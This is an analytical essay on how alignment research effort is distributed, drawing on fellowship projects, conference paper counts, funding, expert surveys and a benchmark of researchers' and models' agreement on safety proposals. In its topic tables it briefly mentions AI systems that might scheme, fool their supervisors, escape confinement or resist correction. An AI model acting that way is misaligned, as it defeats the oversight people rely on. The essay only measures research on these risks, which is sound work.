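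MATS's *Autumn 2026* page lists seven tracks: empirical research, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and founding organisations. The last two are new. Within each track, mentors lead streams with their own research agendas. As in the summer cohort, mentors differ in how much freedom they give fellows. Two mentors who study scheming, in which an AI system pursues hidden goals, set the overall direction, while one biosecurity mentor gives fellows "wide latitude".

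A single stream can also cover several subjects. Alex Turner's stream, Team Shard, lists papers on steering a language model by changing its internal activity, on removing knowledge from models, and on how training can make a model's written reasoning less revealing. We therefore can't infer what someone studied from the fact that they trained there, let alone what they study now.

### Former fellows and their mentors' subjects

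No one has published how many former fellows now mentor, or how many keep their mentor's subject. Some former fellows have become mentors or started their own research agendas. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, is both an alumnus and a mentor, according to MATS. Jesse Hoogland, whom MATS lists as a notable alumnus of an early cohort, founded Timaeus and developed an agenda called developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a network during training. MATS chose these people as success stories, so their cases can't show how often fellows start their own agendas.

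Other maps of the field record different relationships. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analyses who writes with whom among 4,564 authors. To make the network dense enough to study, it leaves out everyone with only one paper, which removes 78% of authors and probably most newcomers. *What holds AI safety together?* covers 200 papers selected by hand to represent the field's canon, so it has little information about beginners. It finds that the leading AI companies collaborate less with outsiders than universities and non-profits do. *A genealogy of AI safety* follows 18 research directions through 323 events, but it traces ideas and funding, not who trained whom.

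Building the missing record would be laborious but possible. MIT CSAIL's *CSAIL Academic Genealogy*, a family tree of senior researchers at one computer science laboratory, has 1,322 entries and 1,473 links. Its maker started from public genealogies and filled gaps by doing library research and emailing colleagues.

For alignment, the record should begin with applicants instead of alumni. It would list the mentors each person applied to, the projects on offer, and who proposed the project they took. It would then collect their papers and forum posts for at least five years and note when someone left the field. In its 2025 survey of alumni, MATS found that 75% of respondents from one cohort had published since the programme, against 33% from the most recent cohort surveyed. The groups had only 20 and 18 people, but a short follow-up would miss much of the work.

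Comparing texts, as Liénard and colleagues did, would suit alignment better than counting shared citations. Forum posts attract few formal citations, and a threshold of 20 papers would exclude nearly every fellow. Researchers would also need a baseline, since two people in a small field often write about the same thing even when neither trained the other. They could compare each fellow's later work with the mentor's work and with the work of other mentors who had ranked that fellow highly as an applicant. If it resembled both equally, the mentor had probably not changed the fellow's interests much.

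MATS could match the 2,109 trios in Liénard and colleagues' final model in under five years, counting its existing alumni and about 360 new fellows a year. Judges would also have to rate the importance of the topics without knowing who had trained each author, because a fellow who leaves a mentor's subject may move to a worse one.

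## Counts of alignment papers by topic

Without career records for alignment fellows, counts of papers by topic are the best evidence of which problems alignment researchers work on. They offer a partial test of Wentworth's claim that very few researchers work on the core problems.

The largest count covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), a project that BlueDot helped to fund, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers these conferences had accepted since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. The model put each paper into one of four classes: safety of advanced AI, truthfulness and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It found 2,328 safety papers, or 4.2% of the total, and assigned each to one of 17 subjects.

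| Year | Safety research as a share of all papers | Number on safety | Number on any subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The share has grown more than fivefold since 2023 and about 25-fold since 2019, though the 2019 comparison starts from only nine papers. Some of the increase may come from people now using "safety research" to describe work they would once have called something else.

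The total is also sensitive to small errors by the model. If it wrongly labelled 1% of the non-safety papers as safety research, about 535 of the 2,328 papers counted would not belong in the total. The researchers published the model's reasoning for each paper, so anyone can check its decisions, but they describe the boundary between safety and the neighbouring classes as inherently fuzzy.

Every paper counts equally, whether a student or a professor wrote it and whether or not it reduces any danger. The researchers who made the counts considered scoring each paper's relevance to extreme risks, but found that language models judged this poorly and that even people sometimes disagreed. The counts also leave out rejected papers, workshop papers, preprints, reports and forum posts, which make up a large part of safety research. So a subject with few counted papers may have few researchers, or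 many who publish elsewhere.

### Where the conference papers cluster

Four of the 17 subjects account for 73% of the safety papers.

| Subject | What researchers do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Study what happens inside trained networks | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | Train models to behave as intended | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | Make models withstand inputs designed to fool them | 298 | 13% |
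| Red-teaming | Attack models to find their weaknesses | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | Build filters and other protections around models | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | Help people supervise AI whose work is hard to check | 164 | 7% |
| Agent foundations | Develop mathematical theories of goal-directed reasoning | 27 | 1% |
| Ten other subjects | Study dangerous capabilities, deception, policy and more | 240 | 10% |

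How clustered the field looks depends partly on how it is divided into topics. Adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards all deal with attacks on models or defences against those attacks, and together they have 783 papers, more than interpretability. Splitting interpretability into its many methods would make it look less dominant, while including work from the neighbouring class on explainability would make it look larger.

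The small number of papers on agent foundations fits Wentworth's description of the field, but it doesn't show that newcomers considered and rejected the subject. Many theorists post their work on forums instead of submitting it to machine-learning conferences. As *A genealogy of AI safety* recounts, MIRI also turned from technical research to communications and policy in 2024. That left theorists with one fewer employer, whatever newcomers wanted to study.

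AI control, like theory, is nearly absent. The conferences accepted only nine papers on it. Control research looks for ways to use an AI system safely even if the system is trying to undermine its supervisors. Control researchers run experiments on existing models, so a preference for experiments over theory can't explain this gap.

### Changes since 2020

Adversarial robustness had the most papers at the conferences from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Papers on dangerous capabilities, monitoring and scheming, which had been almost nonexistent, began to appear.

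Preprints show in more detail how the mix of topics changed. *A genealogy of AI safety* includes yearly keyword searches of preprints for individual topics, and a combined search that counts each safety paper once. The interpretability search uses narrow terms because "interpretability" alone had returned many ordinary machine learning papers. The search for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers, also covers related methods.

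| Year | All safety preprints | Interpretability | RLHF and related methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 351 | 69 | 25 |
| 2022 | 427 | 81 | 43 |
| 2023 | 890 | 125 | 275 |
| 2024 | 2,191 | 257 | 1,010 |
| 2025 | 3,813 | 657 | 1,777 |

The number of interpretability preprints grew almost tenfold in four years, but the whole field grew slightly faster. Interpretability preprints equalled about 20% of the safety total in 2021, 12% in 2024 and 17% in 2025. For RLHF, the figure rose from 7% to 47%. The counts come from separate searches, so these percentages are not exact shares, but they suggest that interpretability roughly kept pace with the field while RLHF grew much faster.

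RLHF is also the standard way to prepare commercial chatbots, so many people who write about it may be trying to make products more useful. Their papers can appear in a count of alignment research even if they never chose RLHF over a harder alignment problem.

### Who writes the conference papers

The researchers who classified the safety papers searched their first pages and acknowledgements for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They confirmed a connection for about 600 of some 2,300 papers. The share fell from five of nine papers in 2019 to 150 of the 954 they could retrieve (16%) in 2026.

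*How much of ML research is about AI safety* describes this share as shrinking slightly, but its totals imply a larger fall. If 150 of the roughly 600 connected papers are from 2026, about a third of the earlier papers had a connection, twice the 2026 share. The researchers estimate they missed about 10% of connections, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%.

The search found no connection to the listed organisations for the other 804 papers from 2026, which is almost four times the number of safety papers the conferences accepted from 2019 to 2023 combined. The list included Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so it was broader than the circle of effective altruist donors and programmes that critics describe.

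General AI institutions also dominate a separate count. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from ETO, a project that tracks research worldwide, lists Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the largest producers of AI safety articles. Tsinghua University comes fifth, and the rest of the top ten are American.

These findings limit how much Wentworth's story about Alice and Bob can explain. Most of the papers credit no alignment funder, so such funders can't have kept most of these authors in the field by renewing their grants. University researchers have other reasons to choose publishable subjects, such as earning a doctorate or tenure. Many may never have been choosing among alignment problems. For example, a computer-vision specialist who has worked on adversarial robustness for years might now describe the same work as safety.

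The community could still influence outsiders through its papers, courses and public arguments, which might not appear in acknowledgements. A useful test would be to compare the subjects of the 600 connected papers with those of the rest. If both groups cluster on the same subjects, the cause is more likely to be the incentives of machine learning as a whole than anything specific to alignment.

MATS, a fellowship for newcomers to the field, leads the list of organisations with 48 papers, followed by Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. The ranking favours MATS because a fellowship gets credit for a paper even if it appears only in the acknowledgements, while a company gets credit only for work it leads. If every affiliation counts, Google DeepMind appears on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Fellows often write papers with company researchers,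 so the companies may have influenced the subjects of those papers.

### How concentrated the funding is

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, far more than any other philanthropic funder. The Long-Term Future Fund is next with 10, followed by the Future of Life Institute with eight. Still, Open Philanthropy supported only about 5% of all the safety papers and a fifth of those with a known connection.

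Funding is less concentrated than these acknowledgements suggest. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists individual grants worth $764 million. Of this, $177 million came from Open Philanthropy, about $159 million from the British government's AI Security Institute, and $144 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another philanthropic funder. The Long-Term Future Fund gave less than $4 million but was still the second most acknowledged funder, perhaps because it supports people who write papers rather than institutions.

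Public funders have become important since 2023, and many papers from their grants have yet to appear. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants from the Alignment Project, an international coalition with £27 million. Newcomers can now apply to more funders than appear in the acknowledgements of past papers.

Interpretability was the largest subject at the conferences, but only about $1 million of the listed grant money was specifically for it. Evaluations, which test what AI systems can do or tend to do, received nearly $97 million, almost all of it in 2024 and 2025. The list leaves out what companies spend on their own staff and puts general support for training programmes in a separate category, so it is weak evidence against the view that company leaders and grantmakers made interpretability popular.

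### Preprints, forum posts and staff

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers much of the work that the conference count misses. It draws on preprints, the Alignment Forum, LessWrong and other sources for work from the year to November 2025. It sorts about 800 links into roughly 70 research agendas and estimates the number of full-time staff for many of them. Coefficient Giving funded the review.

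The compilers spent only about two hours on each entry. According to the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology*, they tried to include early ideas that are hard to describe, but mostly found "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that someone can already write a paper about. A reader from AE Studio, a company in the review, found that three titles listed for the company's research did not exist, although the links led to real work. The compilers corrected the titles, but the mistake is a reason to treat the lists as approximate.

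Excluding the separate lists for AI companies, the agendas contain 772 entries, some of them repeated. Interpretability has 202, or 26%, close to its share of the conference papers. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists 183 papers on evaluations under *Evals*, including 57 on red-teaming. Theory has 65 entries, or 8%. Agent foundations in the narrow sense has only 10, again about 1%, but a newcomer interested in theory has several other agendas to choose from.

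The selection below shows how poorly the number of papers reflects the number of people.

| Agenda | Outputs listed | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Improving models' behaviour during and after training | 18 | More than 500 |
| Reverse engineering of networks | 33 | 100–200 |
| Safeguards around models | 6 | More than 100 |
| Red-teaming | 57 | More than 100 |
| Sparse coding (separating a network's activity into concepts) | 44 | 50–100 |
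| AI control | 22 | 5–50 |
| Natural abstractions (how minds form shared concepts) | 10 | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of agents) | 6 | 3 |

More than 100 people work on safeguards, but the review lists only six outputs on the subject, compared with 44 on sparse coding from perhaps half as many people. Companies do much of the work on safeguards and have less reason to publish it. A subject can therefore have the most papers without having the most people. The count for training is more than 500 people, close to the earlier estimate of about 600 for the whole technical field, because it includes company staff who prepare commercial models.

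Adding up these staff estimates would be misleading, since one person can appear under several agendas. The upper estimates for interpretability alone total more than 900. Each of the eight theory agendas with a figure is estimated to have at most 10 people, including natural abstractions, the agenda associated with Wentworth. These estimates are better support than the conference papers for his view that few people do such work.

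The three people working on the learning-theoretic agenda have six outputs, more per person than in sparse coding. However, one of the six is a LessWrong page that collects posts on a topic, and forum posts take less time to write than conference papers.

The review also shows that researchers were doing much more work on control than the conference count suggests. It lists 22 outputs on the subject in one year, compared with nine conference papers since 2019.

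### Which problems the agendas address

Arb Research's compilers also guessed which of 13 fundamental problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded. The problems come from a list that the researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) published in 2023, and represent what the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety calls the "orthodox" view of alignment. The review's *Orthodox Problems* gives these totals, in which one agenda can count toward several problems.

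| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may fail in new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligence could fool human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence could hack the software that supervises it | 13 |
| AI systems with different goals may all seek resources and self-preservation | 8 |
| A confined AI might escape | 8 |
| An AI pursuing a goal has reasons to resist correction | 6 |
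| Measures to prevent catastrophe should be fair | 4 |
| Humans may be unable to negotiate values with a superintelligence | 3 |
| Humanlike minds are not necessarily safe | 3 |
| Someone else may deploy an unsafe system first | 3 |
| Preventing catastrophe may require dangerous AI | 1 |
| Plans to prevent catastrophe may be too complex to understand | 0 |

Some of the gaps exist because the review leaves out policy and strategy, where people would be most likely to study how to stop someone else from deploying an unsafe system. The low count for resistance to correction is harder to explain this way, since that is a technical problem.

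The three most common problems are hard by Wentworth's standards. Carol's worry about tampered sensors resembles the problem of AI fooling its supervisors, which 26 agendas address. But the compilers recorded what an agenda might achieve, not how close its researchers were to achieving it, so Carol's agenda could still be counted under that problem even if she added an assumption that removed the main difficulty.

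The review also labels some agendas by how difficult a version of alignment they are meant to handle. Reverse engineering of networks, one of the more popular agendas, is labelled "worst-case", as is control. Red-teaming and sparse coding are labelled "average". So some popular agendas have very ambitious aims, although the daily work on them may involve much easier tasks.

### Projects offered to newcomers

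Fellowship projects are the closest available measure of what newcomers work on. SPAR, a large part-time fellowship, is especially useful because it does not require research experience and many of its participants have none. Its website listed 137 projects for spring 2026, and mentors probably proposed the subjects of most of them.

SPAR counted about 58 projects on alignment, evaluations or control, 45 on policy and governance, 21 on security, and 18 on mechanistic interpretability (working out the algorithms inside a neural network). Eleven were on biosecurity, seven on the philosophy of AI and six on AI welfare. These numbers add up to more than the total of 137 projects because a project can have several labels.

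Mechanistic interpretability accounted for about 13% of SPAR's projects, while interpretability, defined more broadly, made up 28% of the conference papers. Policy and governance accounted for a third of the projects but only 1% of the papers. Anyone who judged newcomers by conference papers would miss most of this policy work. SPAR doesn't count theory separately, so its figures can't show how many beginners had a chance to try it.

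MATS has published less detailed figures over a longer period. The *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* reports that a third of that summer's final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations and a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability. Fellows were therefore working on evaluations before the large grants for them arrived in 2024 and 2025. At the end of the programme, 75% of fellows still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment, which gave them a reason to prefer subjects that conferences accept.

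For winter 2025, MATS deliberately reduced the share of interpretability and increased the shares of evaluations, oversight and control. It had places for about 80 fellows, but 87 prospective mentors had asked for 223 fellows. An advisory board helped it choose about 40 mentors, and this choice largely determined the projects on offer. Because the programme itself changed the subject mix, comparing the mix across cohorts would not show what newcomers prefer.

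A commenter on MATS's retrospective for winter 2023–24 also argued that a cohort's interests depend on the programme and how it selects people. Fellows still have some freedom. In the stream that Anthropic's researchers run, for example, they can pitch their own projects or choose from those that mentors pitch. But MATS tells applicants that these projects usually lead to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author, so even a fellow who pitches a project has reason to pick one that will produce a paper.

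## Surveys and expert ratings of which safety research matters

Paper counts show where alignment researchers publish, but the charge against newcomers also assumes that popular problems are worth less than neglected ones. To test that assumption, someone has to judge what each problem is worth, and the obvious people to ask are researchers who know the field. Their answers help only if they agree reasonably often and have good grounds for their opinions.

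### Fifty-three experts and 105 areas

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, ran the most detailed survey. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 did so. They chose the categories that matched their expertise and said how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, with two statements about each area:

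- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances.

An area's "promise" is its average importance multiplied by its average tractability, so the maximum is 25. These areas came top.

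| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | People who rated importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 |
| 2 | Testing whether models could help build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
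| 5 | Testing hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |
| 7 | Measuring how groups of AI agents behave | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 | 7 |
| 8 | Security of multi-agent systems | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 | 7 |

The respondents made 546 assessments, about five per area. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas with fewer than three ratings on either question and ranked the other 76. The exact order means little because so few people rated each area. All three people who rated the importance of the top area gave it 5. If one of them had given it 3, it would have fallen to sixth place. The scores for monitoring agents and detecting hidden abilities are more reliable, because more people rated those areas and their ratings were close together.

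Many respondents were probably rating their own kind of work, because O'Brien and colleagues picked example papers for each area and mainly invited each paper's first author. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check how much this raised the scores. All but one of the respondents gave at least one area 4 or more on both questions, as we would expect if most people think their own speciality deserves money. They may be right, since people often choose a speciality because they think it matters.

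The definitions also favour some kinds of research. A theorist might make real progress in two years that nobody could measure, and Wentworth complained that people prefer work whose progress is easy to see. A threshold of 100 deaths is also far below the threat to humanity's survival that worries him. Respondents also could not use the scale to rate research as harmful. One feared that research on forecasting abilities, the top-ranked area, would also help make AI more capable, which could offset its safety benefits.

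### Hard problems and theory

Some areas, most of them in security, scored much higher on importance than on tractability. Controlling access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. Protecting the supply chain for hardware and software scored 4.57 and 3.00. O'Brien and colleagues think these problems need bigger budgets and more than two years. A fellow working alone for three months could do little about them, so it may be sensible for newcomers to avoid them even though the field needs someone to solve them.

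Eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that Alice gave up and Carol avoided in Wentworth's story, also belongs to this group. It averaged 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability across eight raters. Debate, the method Bob worked on, averaged 4.10 and 3.50 across ten. These ratings fit Wentworth's view that eliciting latent knowledge is the harder problem, but they imply that success on debate would do nearly as much good. Debate ranked 32nd by promise score and eliciting latent knowledge ranked 39th.

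Theoretical research ranked low. The last three places went to theories of how neural networks learn in general, though only three people rated each of them. Topics closer to Wentworth's interests had more raters but also ranked low. Decision theory came 53rd, and embedded agency, which studies agents that are part of the world they reason about, came 59th, with average scores from 11 people of 3.55 for importance and 3.09 for tractability. The demand for quick, measurable progress does not explain embedded agency's low rank, because it would still rank 58th on importance alone.

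One participant in the debate over Wentworth's essay recalled colleagues who admitted avoiding the real problems because those were too hard. If most experts felt that way about agent theory, they should have rated it as very important but intractable. They rated eliciting latent knowledge somewhat this way, but not embedded agency.

Wentworth could reply that the survey's respondents came from the field whose judgement he distrusts. If people like Alice leave the field, they don't appear on lists of experts either. O'Brien and colleagues did look for people who had written about embedded agency, but nobody knows how many of them answered.

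The averages also hide strong disagreements. Raters were most divided about building provably safe AI systems, and almost as divided about feature and circuit analysis, which tries to identify the concepts and algorithms inside a network. Seven people rated the importance of feature and circuit analysis, with a mean of 3.43 and a variance of 2.95. Three 5s, a 4, two 2s and a 1 would produce those figures. A newcomer could hear that the work was essential or nearly worthless, depending on which rater they asked.

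### Ratings beside paper counts

The subjects used to count ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS papers don't exactly match the survey's areas, so the table below pairs each subject with the areas that seem closest.

| Subject of conference papers | Papers | Share of safety papers | Related survey areas, with their rank out of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% | Validating and applying methods (13), how structure develops in training (50), foundations (55), features and circuits (60) |
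| Red-teaming and safeguards | 485 | 21% | Defending against prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules (51) |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% | Effects of fine-tuning (28), adversarial training (42), training on AI feedback (69) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% | Robustness to altered inputs (65) |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% | Debate (32), two methods that split hard tasks into easier ones (47 and 63) |
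| Dangerous-capability evaluation | 55 | 2% | Weapons (2), hacking (5), hidden abilities (6), size of cyber threats (9) |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2% | Monitoring AI agents (4) |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 2% | Measurement (7), security (8), unexpected group behaviour (11) |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1% | Testing for deception and scheming (3) |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1% | Decision theory (53), embedded agency (59) |
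| Control | 9 | Under 1% | Controlling untrusted models (15) |

By this rough matching, ten of the survey's top 15 areas fall under five subjects: dangerous-capability evaluation, monitoring, multi-agent safety, scheming, and control. Together these subjects have 196 papers, or 8% of the total. Adversarial robustness has 298 papers, and the survey area that most closely matches it ranks 65th.

The ratings support part of the charge that AI alignment rewards the wrong problems. The experts wanted more work on several subjects that conferences rarely publish, and saw less urgent need for more on some that conferences publish often. But the subjects they favoured mostly involve practical tests of current models, which produce visible results quickly. A newcomer who switched from adversarial robustness to testing models' hacking ability would be following the experts' advice, but Wentworth might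 not see much improvement. The experts also gave low ratings to agent foundations, the rarely published subject closest to what he wants.

Interpretability shows how a topic can be both popular and well rated. Validating and applying its methods ranked 13th, with scores of 4.38 for importance and 4.00 for tractability, and the raters largely agreed. But the conference count groups this work with feature and circuit analysis, which ranked 60th, so researchers could be writing hundreds of interpretability papers but too few of the kind the experts wanted.

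A few subjects also dominate a second count. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. Of 2,182 safety papers, 34.9% were on interpretability, 19.3% on red-teaming and 18.2% on alignment training. The two counts share many papers because both include ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, but Silva used different definitions and seven more conferences.

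Silva also found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics. This fits the suspicion that researchers choose problems whose results a computer can score, though much of machine learning relies on such metrics whatever the subject. Silva's main argument is that safety researchers define catastrophe in a way that leaves out harms such as racism. The think tank's survey can't settle that dispute, because every area in fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy had too few raters to be ranked. Respondents also suggested 16 technical directions missing from its list.

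A subject can be rare at conferences without being neglected. Companies, government institutes and non-profits such as METR do much of the work on dangerous capabilities, and they often publish it elsewhere. Arb Research's review and the grant lists both show far more activity on evaluations than the conference papers do. Survey respondents were asked what an extra $10 million would achieve, which is the right question for a newcomer. But the ratings date from early 2025, so the next researcher to join may add less now than they suggest.

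### What safety leaders wanted in 2026

A survey in February 2026 asked more broadly which fields most needed significantly more resources. The respondents were attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival. Fifty-nine let the organisers publish their answers, and 58 of them answered this question, picking up to three of 14 fields. Only 15%, or about nine people, picked technical safety research, which came tenth. The top choices were advocacy, policy and governance, campaigns aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States.

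These leaders had only three choices, so some may have left out technical research even though they value it, especially since it already has more people than policy and advocacy combined, by the estimates for September 2025. Still, the result suggests that people who argue about which technical topic a newcomer should choose can overlook a larger choice, between technical work and policy. Applicants to SPAR face that choice, since it offers many policy projects.

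The same people also rated whether the field should spend more or less on particular dangers, on a scale from −2 to +2. On average, they leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk that a misaligned AI takes over (−0.14). Those who expected AI to be able to automate more than 90% of jobs by 2032 leaned towards spending more, while those who expected this later leaned towards spending less. People can therefore disagree about the value of alignment research because they disagree about when its problems will arise.

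Critics objected that the organisers had selected attendees for shared views. One described an echo chamber in which organisers invite people partly for their opinions, give them memos by prominent members of the same group, poll them, and present the results as what leaders believe. This critic guessed that the attendees represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser agreed that the event selected for concern about existential risk, but said that attendees' votes had determined which memos became prominent and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading them.

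Another critic distinguished several camps, including academic machine-learning researchers, people who want to pause AI development, and the circle around MIRI. This critic thought a better test of diversity would be whether the organisers had invited the strongest opponents of the consensus from each camp. An attendee thought that about half the camps had decent representation. Similar answers from 59 respondents are weaker evidence if most of them had read the same arguments than if they had formed their views independently.

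The wording also makes the average answer hard to interpret. Some respondents may have voted for more money for every danger, while others may have assumed a fixed budget and moved money from one danger to another.

AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in 2024. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that they generally did not think existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well, or that the field was on track to solve alignment. This supports Wentworth's suspicion that researchers are missing something, but researchers who see gaps may still disagree about how to fill them.

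### How often researchers prefer the same proposal

A newcomer has to choose a project, not a whole area. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how far researchers agree when judging individual projects. They wanted to test whether AI models can judge safety research, which the models would have to do if they took over some of it. No answer key existed, so Baig and colleagues used human preferences instead and looked for cases where people agreed.

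They asked ten researchers from MATS and Constellation, an AI safety research centre, to judge 135 proposals. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had written three for each of 45 questions. The researchers had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety.

Four researchers judged each set of three proposals. Each first worked alone, scoring every proposal from 1 to 5 overall and reporting weak, medium or strong confidence for the set. They then split into two pairs, discussed their differences and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each person's preferences only with those of the other pair, so agreement that two people reached by talking to each other would not count.

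This comparison gives inter-rater agreement, or how often two judges prefer the same item. Coin tosses would agree 50% of the time.

| Judgements compared | Comparisons without ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 328 | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 285 | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 70 | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 58 | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least 2 points apart | 18 | 83% |
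| Final benchmark | 85 | 77% |

At first, the researchers agreed on 53% of judgements, barely more than chance. After discussion, agreement across all judgements fell to 49%. It rose only among judgements made with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. The published gain of 15 points compares all judgements before discussion with only the strongly confident ones afterwards, so it combines the effect of discussion with the effect of discarding less confident opinions. With only 58 comparisons, the 68% has a margin of error of at least 12 points either way.

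The proposals may have been unusually hard to tell apart. One model wrote all of them, and an automated process had already removed those it rated weaker. Nearly three quarters of the scores were 2 or 3. Fellowship applications vary more, so selectors probably agree more often than these researchers did.

The raters also spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and a commenter on *TASTE* doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. Mentors who have thought about a project for weeks might agree more, or have firmer reasons to disagree.

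### The filtering behind 77%

Baig and colleagues wanted a benchmark of clear preferences, so they kept only pairs in which one researcher had strong confidence after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. There were too few such pairs within the sets of three, so they also paired proposals that answered different questions. This gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten pairs. That left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

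Often neither researcher in the other pair had rated both proposals, so Baig and colleagues compared one person's score for the first proposal with one person's score for the second. This method gave 77% agreement on the 85 proposal pairs without ties. Requiring the same person to have scored both proposals gave 83% agreement but covered only 50 pairs.

The 77% applies to large differences that a confident person noticed after talking to a colleague, so it doesn't show that two safety researchers will usually agree about which of two projects a newcomer should take. One person also supplied about 40% of the final labels, although other researchers checked those labels.

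Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 23% of cases, people had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations or how future AI systems would behave. In another 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. Misreading accounted for 17%, unclear writing for 6%, and ignorance of earlier work for 9%.

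More careful reading would remove some of these disagreements, but the two largest groups of them resemble the dispute between Wentworth and his critics. They are also about whether methods for today's systems will work on later ones, and how much weight tractability deserves.

### How AI models did

Baig and colleagues asked 19 models which proposal in each pair the researchers had preferred. Scores ranged from 41% to 60%, with Anthropic's Fable 5 scoring highest. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so most of the models' scores were indistinguishable from chance. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer.

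The models did worst when both proposals answered the same question. They gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered it, although they were told to judge the research on its merits. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 points on these pairs.

Commenters pointed out that the researchers could discuss their judgements and the models could not. One of the benchmark's creators accepted that it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Because the 77% is a score for researchers who could confer, the gap between models and a researcher working alone is probably smaller than the headline numbers suggest. For now, a newcomer has little reason to rely on a model instead of experts when choosing between two safety projects, but the researchers' unfiltered opinions did not agree with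 one another much better.

### Agreement and correctness

People can agree and be wrong. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each rater independently picks it with probability q. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If two raters are each right 80% of the time, they agree 68% of the time, which is the agreement rate for confident judgements after discussion. They would agree at the same rate if each were right only 20% of the time, so we can't tell from any measure of agreement whether the raters are usually right or usually wrong.

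Low agreement is more informative, because it limits how accurate the raters can be. If raters are equally reliable, 53% agreement implies that each is right at most about 62% of the time. The limit is lower if they share mistakes, which is likely because the ten researchers came from two organisations in a small field where people read many of the same papers and posts.

The same caution applies to the surveys. Sixteen people who agree that detecting hidden abilities is important may all have noticed a real danger or all followed the same fashion, and their ratings would look the same either way.

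Nobody has carried out the proposals in each pair to find out which would have done more good. Even if someone did, people would have to decide what counted as success. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure research taste in AI models, tests how well they predict the speed at which papers will gain citations. This gives an objective answer, but *TastyBench* acknowledges that citations may be a flawed measure. The biomedical evidence supports this doubt, because novel papers often take longer to attract citations than conventional ones.

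Experts can't yet give newcomers a reliable list of low-value problems. Many of them agree that some areas are promising, and a low rating from several specialists is a reason to examine a crowded topic closely before joining it. Neither proves that the people already working on a crowded topic chose badly.

One result from the proposal study suggests that taste may not be why newcomers end up doing easy work. Baig and colleagues asked five AI models which proposal in each pair was newer and which one a two-person team was more likely to finish. When the researchers only had to judge proposals, they tended to favour newer and harder projects. Their preferences correlated positively with novelty (0.36 to 0.51) and negatively with ease of completion (−0.29 to −0.42).

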